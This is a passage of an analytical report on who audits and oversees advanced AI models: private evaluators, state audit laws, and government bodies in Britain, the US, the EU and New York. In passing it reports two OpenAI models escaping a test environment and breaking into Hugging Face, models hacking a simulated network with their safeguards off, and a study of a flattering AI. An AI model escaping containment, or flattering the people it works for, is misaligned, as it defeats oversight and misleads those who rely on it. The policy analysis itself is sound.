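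A public overseer also brings back some of the political risk that private auditors seemed to avoid. In June 2026, the PCAOB proposed to drop several Biden-era rules, including one that made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The same month, its chair announced plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). By August it was preparing to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has not retreated everywhere, however, and in November it created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

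### Credit rating agencies after 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest ratings to many investments built from risky home loans, and those investments later lost much of their value.

Research that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that rating agencies' business interests affected their judgement. At one agency, the internal team that monitored existing ratings assessed complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Another study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

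The reforms that followed mostly left this arrangement in place. Under a 2008 agreement between the agencies and New York's attorney general, borrowers had to pay in advance, so that an agency would not lose its fee by giving a poor rating. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services agencies could sell to the companies they rated. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate certain investments, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat, but the final act ordered a study of the idea instead. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

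There seems to be no series of polls about rating agencies like Gallup's on accountants, so it is hard to say whether public confidence in the agencies returned. Investors' continued use of the ratings is weak evidence of trust, because financial regulations in many countries rely on credit ratings, and some investors had to use them whatever they thought of the agencies.

### Who checks advanced AI models

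A small group of private organisations, mostly non-profits, evaluates the most advanced AI models. METR tests what models can do and reviews companies' assessments of their own risks. Apollo Research looks mainly for signs that models deceive people, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce examines models' internal workings. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on how to audit AI companies. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, and that the whole field, including government institutes, had only a few hundred full-time specialists.

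Brundage works at AVERI, and several co-authors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce. These organisations would benefit if more companies had to be audited, which is a reason for caution about the paper's recommendations. Its account of how evaluators work now is more convincing because it is unflattering to the authors' own field.

Philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the evaluators' money. Their contracts with the companies are usually confidential, so outsiders can seldom tell how much an evaluator depends on a particular company. Replacing company fees with donations may not remove the conflict of interest, because an evaluator still needs a company's permission to test its next model before release, and a harsh report could put that permission at risk.

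Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the evaluator can examine |
| --- | --- |
| Black-box | The model's answers to the evaluator's questions |
| Grey-box | Part of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning |
| White-box | All of the model's internal workings |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, computer code, company documents, or versions of the model without safety limits |

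In January 2026, most evaluators had only black-box access, often the same as any customer's. METR and Apollo were among the few that had received more. The deepest access on record included models' written reasoning, some unpublished documents, model versions without the usual safety limits, and one staff interview. Evaluators rarely got a model more than a few weeks before launch.

The contract also determines what an evaluator may publish, and companies have considerable influence over the timing and content. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testers without naming them. METR has had more freedom. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, and after reading one safety document in full, it could say publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

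Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor must trust what the company says. They count METR's review of Anthropic among the first audits at the lowest level, and they want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at either of the top two levels. For now, even a completely independent auditor would have to accept much of what the company said.

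### The first laws on AI auditors

Several American states have begun to regulate private AI auditors. Much of the debate is about independent verification organisations, private auditors that a government licenses or approves to check AI systems.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of July 2026 is the first state law to require AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act, explains any important departures from it and discloses its own conflicts of interest. State officials can see the report, and the company must publish a summary (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*,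 2026). The auditor must have access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026).

However, each developer in Illinois hires its own auditor, and much of the audit checks whether the developer followed a safety plan it wrote itself, so a company with a weak plan could pass. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement follows separately, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), so there are no results to judge yet.

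Under a law California adopted in September 2026, companies can choose whether to use state-approved verification organisations. A state agency has until 2028 to set the criteria for approving them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence (CIO Dive).

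Under the California law, a verification organisation may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses if the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rule would prevent the crudest corruption, but a company could still choose an auditor known for leniency and replace one that criticised it. The state will be able to withdraw approval from auditors with conflicts of interest, but false reports were common in Gujarat even though its regulator could decertify dishonest auditors. The law does not require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditors' tests.

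Other governments have taken smaller steps. Virginia ordered a study of verification organisations in April, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot scheme. In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. The draft would have a federal centre license verification organisations and require large developers to hire one twice a year. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft, followed in July and also proposes audits.

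### Arguments for and against private verification

Supporters argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with new models. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditors would prevent any single institution from controlling AI oversight, although they want the government to set standards and punish negligent auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison is fair, but accounting firms can fail too, as Arthur Andersen did when it approved Enron's misleading accounts while Enron was paying it.

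Some of the companies that would face audits support them. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, and OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside reviews at the federal level (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). They may want a credible way to reassure customers, or a single national rule in place of many state ones. People who distrust AI companies may take this support as a sign that the audits will be mild. That suspicion could be more common among Americans under 30, who were less likely than adults as a whole to trust businesses with AI in the Gallup and Bentley University survey.

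Business groups object that AI auditing barely exists as a profession. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations told legislators that AI auditors lack common standards, a code of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. TechNet, one of these associations, also warned that states could impose conflicting requirements.

Other critics fear that the audits will be too weak. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poorly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It adds in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful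 step but argues that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and truly independent auditors verify them.

A few proposals would stop companies from paying their auditors directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. This is the closest of the proposals to the Gujarat design. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, but recommend no particular model because there is so little evidence about which would work.

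The clearinghouse has its own weaknesses. Joining the fee scheme would be voluntary, and the most careless companies would have the least reason to join. The proposal also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, which could affect a federal clearinghouse too.

Parts of the Gujarat system would be hard to copy. Two technicians can measure the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar readings, but tests of an AI model can give different results after small changes in the settings, and the company may update the model before anyone repeats them. Paying auditors for accuracy would be difficult without a reliable correct answer to compare their findings with. Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can test an advanced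 AI model for dangers such as biological risks. Payment from a central fund looks easier to introduce, since it requires no new testing methods.

### Whether a certification label raises trust

Most people will never read an AI audit. At best, they might see a label saying that a system has passed one.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews research in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors (automated investment services) said certification was very important when choosing a financial adviser. In the experiments it reviews, seals on shopping websites increased customers' trust, but a 2024 study of AI certification labels found no effect. A 2008 study also found that labels had no effect on trust, perhaps because participants did not know or understand them. People would not know or understand a new AI auditor's label either, however careful the audit.

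The review also describes research from 2020 suggesting that labels raise trust in less trustworthy systems but add nothing once a system is trustworthy enough. If that is right, companies with the worst products would gain the most from a label, and a label that anyone could buy would be, in O'Neill's terms, worse than useless.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* describes a 2026 experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that flattered its users. A label that disclosed the flattery reduced trust in the system's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, but the warnings had little effect on how far people followed its advice. A certificate could similarly improve what people say about an AI system without changing how much they rely on it.

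There is even less evidence on whether people notice who issued a label. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), participants had mixed feelings about companies certifying themselves, and one wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". But an interviewer had asked them to think about labels, and a customer choosing a chatbot may not look so closely. If customers treat every label alike, a company gains nothing by hiring a strict auditor, and lenient auditors will get the work.

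## How government AI oversight bodies measure up so far

A government body doesn't need fees from the AI companies it examines, so it avoids the conflict of interest that spoiled the pollution audits in Gujarat. But it may need the companies' permission to test their models, and it depends on politicians for its money, leaders and aims. By December 2026, Britain, the United States, the European Union and New York State all had such bodies, with very different powers.

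Britain's AI oversight body is the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

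| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office | New York's DIGIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Government decision | Government decision | The AI Act | The RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Who appoints and can remove its head | The government | The Commerce Department | The European Commission | The Department of Financial Services, whose own head answers to the governor |
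| Budget or staff | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget; 36 staff evaluate models | First full-time employee in September 2026 |
| Access to models | If companies agree | If companies agree | Can demand it | Can demand reports |
| Penalties | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; can order a model off the market | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
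| What it publishes | Test results and research | No recent test reports | Guidance and codes of practice | Annual reports, from 2027 |
| Formal channel for the public | None in law | None in law | Complaints form and whistleblower tool | Complaints to the attorney general, as about any business |

None of these arrangements reserves a role for young people, though they can use the EU's complaints form like anyone else.

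### Powers and resources

Neither the British nor the American body can force a company to do anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute relies on the goodwill of the leading AI companies, and that only new legislation could change this. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that companies in the United States agreed voluntarily under President Biden to share details of their models. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the leading companies are American.

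The AI Office has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when a one-year grace period for companies ended. Gao (2026) reports in *EU AI Regulation Enters the "Substantive Enforcement" Stage*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to fix a problem, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

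The AI Office quickly used the mildest of these powers. On 24 August it sent companies its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It will need experts to use the others, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR, a private evaluator, is about the same size but can choose which models to study, while the AI Office is responsible for every general-purpose model on the EU market.

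New York's law mostly requires companies to disclose information about themselves. Developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million must register, publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold and trivial for the largest companies, so the law's main effect will probably come from publicity.

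Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes later amendments that aligned it with California's law. GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI* adds that a new office will assess large developers and issue annual reports.

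The office shares enforcement of the law with the state's attorney general, Letitia James. In November she announced a unit to enforce it, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. New Yorkers elect their attorney general separately from the governor, which gives enforcement a source of input legitimacy that the other three bodies lack. Election also makes the enforcer a party politician, and the CDC's record suggests that the other party's supporters may judge her decisions by her party.

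### New names and new aims

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees his department. He wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

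The government also had an economic reason. It promised that the institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy", in an announcement that the defence and aerospace trade body ADS republished as *UK AI Security Institute established*. O'Neill's criticism of attempts to increase trust applies to this aim. If the institute finds that a model is dangerous, public confidence in that model ought to fall, but the aim of raising confidence gives the institute a reason to describe bad results gently.

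Critics were more worried about military use of AI. AI Now (2025), a research group that often criticises the technology industry, pointed to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the change as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence and national security, where it thought the models' weaknesses could create new dangers.

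The institute's later work only partly fits that reading. In October 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, listed its subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and risks from autonomous systems, according to *AI Security Institute* (2025), Parallel Parliament's record of parliamentary answers. The institute has also published research in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, a topic that extends beyond defence. But little on the minister's list addresses worries about losing a job or facing an unfair hiring system, and most young Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

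The American change, in June 2025, went further. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The renamed centre would be the industry's main government contact for testing. It would still examine risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, but would also evaluate foreign models and defend American companies against foreign rules the administration considered burdensome.

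Both bodies kept their work on weapons and hacking risks, but the American one also began advocating abroad for the companies whose models it tests. That may make it awkward for the American body to publish a finding that a company's latest model is unsafe.

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump said the government would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). By early November, the centre's name had changed to match. This may be the clearest evidence of how little independence the centre has from the White House.

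Neither government needed a vote in the legislature to change its institute's name or aims, and a future government could change them again as easily. The institutes' results could still be reliable. Voters elect governments partly to set priorities, and an institute that could ignore those priorities would have a weaker claim to legitimacy. A minister can reasonably set an institute's aims, such as studying cyber-attacks, but if the minister can also decide its findings, readers have little reason to trust its reports.

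The handling of findings looks more worrying in the United States than in Britain. According to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, the American centre has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to alter or tone down its findings to suit the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

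The investigation does not show that anyone altered a finding. But when a body publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its assessments were softened, so its credibility suffers even if they were honest.

The centre has also lacked a leader who could resist such pressure. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

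The British institute is also close to its government. In September 2026 Jade Leung became both its vice-chair and the security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October the institute and other bodies jointly issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, a press release about government policy. The main difference from the American centre is that the British institute still publishes its findings.

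### A British warning without a British law

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The institute had built a series of these networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike an earlier, easier one, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no weaknesses planted for an attacker to find.

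Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed even the easier network until April, so the institute concluded that AI's ability to carry out cyber-attacks had advanced very quickly.

The institute disclosed the limits of the test. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. Disclosing an embarrassing mistake is a good sign, because it lets readers discount the result if they think the mistake mattered.

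The report shows that the institute will publish bad news about a company whose cooperation it needs. It was a fairly easy test of independence, though, because OpenAI had already put both models in its own "Critical" category for cyber risk, and the institute's result supported that rating. Publishing would have been much harder if OpenAI had called the models safe. Some customers may also take a warning about a model's power as a recommendation.

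The result did not embarrass the government either. The report that two models could break into a well-protected network came a day after Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI, and it made his speech look timely. In the speech, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. He said Britain would promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

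British law has moved more slowly. In March 2025 the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate on the most powerful AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Parallel Parliament also records that, when asked that July whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first.

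Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that the government's October package included changes to existing legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. There is a reasonable case for starting with an international agreement, because most of the companies that build the most advanced models are outside Britain and might respond to a strict British law by releasing their models there later or not at all. An agreement among large economies would leave them fewer places to avoid strict rules.

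But an international agreement could take years, and Britain is asking other countries to support independent checks while its own institute has no right to see a model. That weakness became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained its access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A British law requiring access might have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House's request.

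Issuing warnings without the power to act on them may damage public credibility more than either the warnings or the lack of power would alone. The institute can tell people that a model can break into a secure network, but neither it nor anyone else in Britain has a dedicated power to delay the model's release. People who hear several such warnings and see nothing happen could reasonably conclude that the warnings are exaggerated or that the government doesn't care. In Schmidt's terms, careful testing gives the institute throughput legitimacy, but the institute cannot produce the results that output legitimacy requires.

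### Consumer protection or politics in the United States

The most forceful American investigation of AI companies in 2026 came from an older regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. In October, Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) revealed that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas covered documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

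The FTC's inquiry could be ordinary consumer protection. If a company says its product is safe and the product then behaves dangerously, the agency has good reason to ask whether the company misled customers. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The FTC would deserve criticism if it ignored such incidents. The inquiry also covers more than one company, which makes it harder to explain as a personal grudge.

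The suspicion that the investigation is political comes partly from its timing. The demand for testimony arrived on the day Anthropic presented its planned share sale to investors, when bad news could be especially costly. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) reports that the investigation opened days after Trump praised the industry's ability to police itself. Someone who distrusts the administration might suspect that it was using the inquiry to pressure companies while publicly promising them freedom.

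Raw Story is a partisan outlet, however, and its account relies on an anonymous official. The FTC later said the inquiry had begun in the summer, before Trump's remarks at the end of September. The contrast with the president's position can also suggest that the FTC acted independently, since an agency that simply followed his wishes might have left the industry alone.

A fair investigation could have begun with the same subpoenas as a political one, and the FTC's recent history makes it harder to tell which this was. For decades the law had protected commissioners from dismissal over policy disagreements, but Trump dismissed the two Democratic members in March 2025. Democrats therefore have less reason to believe that anyone inside the commission would object to a politically motivated case.

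The commission's next steps will be better evidence. If it brings a case, the companies can answer it, a judge can examine the facts and the public can read the arguments. If it treats similar incidents at rival companies alike, the accusation of favouritism will look weak. An investigation that ended quietly after a company made concessions to the White House would look much more political.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the four bodies

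The UK institute has the best record of visible competence. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and other countries' institutes and independent evaluators use its free testing software, Inspect. Their use of Inspect is good evidence of the institute's standing among specialists, who can check the software for themselves. The institute also publishes more than the other three. But it is part of a government department, it has no power over companies, and the law gives the public no way to influence its priorities or complain about its work.

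The American centre is weak on nearly every feature. It has had three names and three heads, one of them acting, in quick succession. It has little money and no power to compel companies, and it has published no reports recently. Its staff may be highly competent, but the public cannot see their work. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which could mean that the company values expert scrutiny or that it doesn't expect the scrutiny to harm it.

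On paper, the AI Office has the strongest combination of features. Its powers come from a law that the European Parliament and national governments approved. A company can respond before the Commission fines it and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, so the procedure resembles the one that persuaded Anna to obey. Gao describes three channels for outsiders: the public complaints form, a route for businesses that build on other companies' models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers.

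The EU's AI Office is less independent than its legal powers suggest, because the European Commission, which runs it, also promotes the European AI industry. The Commission's *AI Act* page presents the law as a way for Europe to both address AI's risks and lead the world. Politicians can also change the rules the office and its national partners enforce. The EU has already postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into other regulated products.

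National governments, which enforce many of the AI Act's other rules, are another weak point. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would act as their contact point, but only eight had done so by March 2026. A person who complains to Brussels about an unfair hiring system may therefore learn that the complaint has to go to a national authority that is not ready to handle it.

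It is too early to judge the competence of New York's office, which got its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). One clear strength of its procedure is that the attorney general must persuade a court before a company pays a fine.

Publication will be harder to get right. The safety reports that companies send to the state are confidential, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests passing them to other states through a secure system that financial regulators already use. That would inform more officials but not the public. Companies must publish separate reports on their models, but they can remove details to protect trade secrets or security if they justify the removal and keep a record of it, according to the law firm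 Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office could make these reports more believable by saying whether the removals were reasonable, as METR did for one of Anthropic's documents.

None of this shows whether the public trusts any of the four bodies, because no published poll seems to have asked about them by name. The closest evidence is Pew's question about trust in the EU to regulate AI, asked more than a year before the AI Office could fine anyone.

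A pollster could fill this gap cheaply by asking New Yorkers about the state's office before the law takes effect on 1 January and again after the office issues its first annual report or fine. The poll would need a "never heard of it" option and enough respondents under 30 to detect a moderate difference between age groups.

### Access and independence

The UK institute's report on OpenAI's models shows why an oversight body might want to work closely with companies. Ordinary customers cannot switch off a model's safeguards, so an outsider who tested the public version might have concluded from its refusals to hack that it was harmless. The institute could find out what the model could do only because it had access the public lacks.

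The same closeness can look like capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and says it works with leading companies to make their models safer. That work may prevent harm, but an institute that helps make a model safer and then tests it is partly checking its own advice, which was one of the problems with Arthur Andersen's work for Enron. Unlike Andersen, the institute earns no consulting fees, but it would lose valuable access if a company stopped sharing its models.

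There is no good evidence that this has influenced the institute's published results. But most people could not tell if it had, and most British adults in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey already worried that the government would favour the technology sector. Young people may be even harder to reassure if young Britons distrust AI companies as much as young Americans do.

Oversight bodies that keep their distance from AI companies can miss important information. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament responsible for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The EU's office had no special relationship with OpenAI and knew no more than any other reader of the post. New York's office will be in a similar position if a company fails to report an incident or describes it misleadingly, because it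 will have few staff and no models to test.

A legal right to access reduces the problem. The EU's AI Office can now demand a model even from a company that dislikes the office, so it has less reason to avoid giving offence. But a company that answers only because the law requires it may answer each question narrowly, and an outsider may not know which questions to ask. An engineer who trusts the testers might mention a strange result that no formal request would have uncovered. An oversight body probably works best with a legal right it seldom has to use and enough experts to notice when a company is holding something back. Britain has the experts but no legal right to access, and the EU, which does have that right, may have too few experts.

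Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, suggest that the UK institute should rely less on early access. It could help set requirements for private companies that test AI, and Britain's national accreditation service could certify those that met them. The institute would then remain useful even if the White House or a developer cut off its access again. But it would also have a stake in an industry that the British government hopes will be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and it might be slow to announce that firms it had helped to grow were running poor tests.

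Being open about their relationship with AI companies would be easier for oversight bodies than any of these reforms. For each test, a body could state which version of the model it received, how long it had, what the company refused to provide and whether the company could delay or change the report. Readers who suspected capture would then have specific claims to check. The UK institute already discloses some of this, and the AI Office could require companies to accept such disclosure. The American centre has stopped publishing and would have to resume first.
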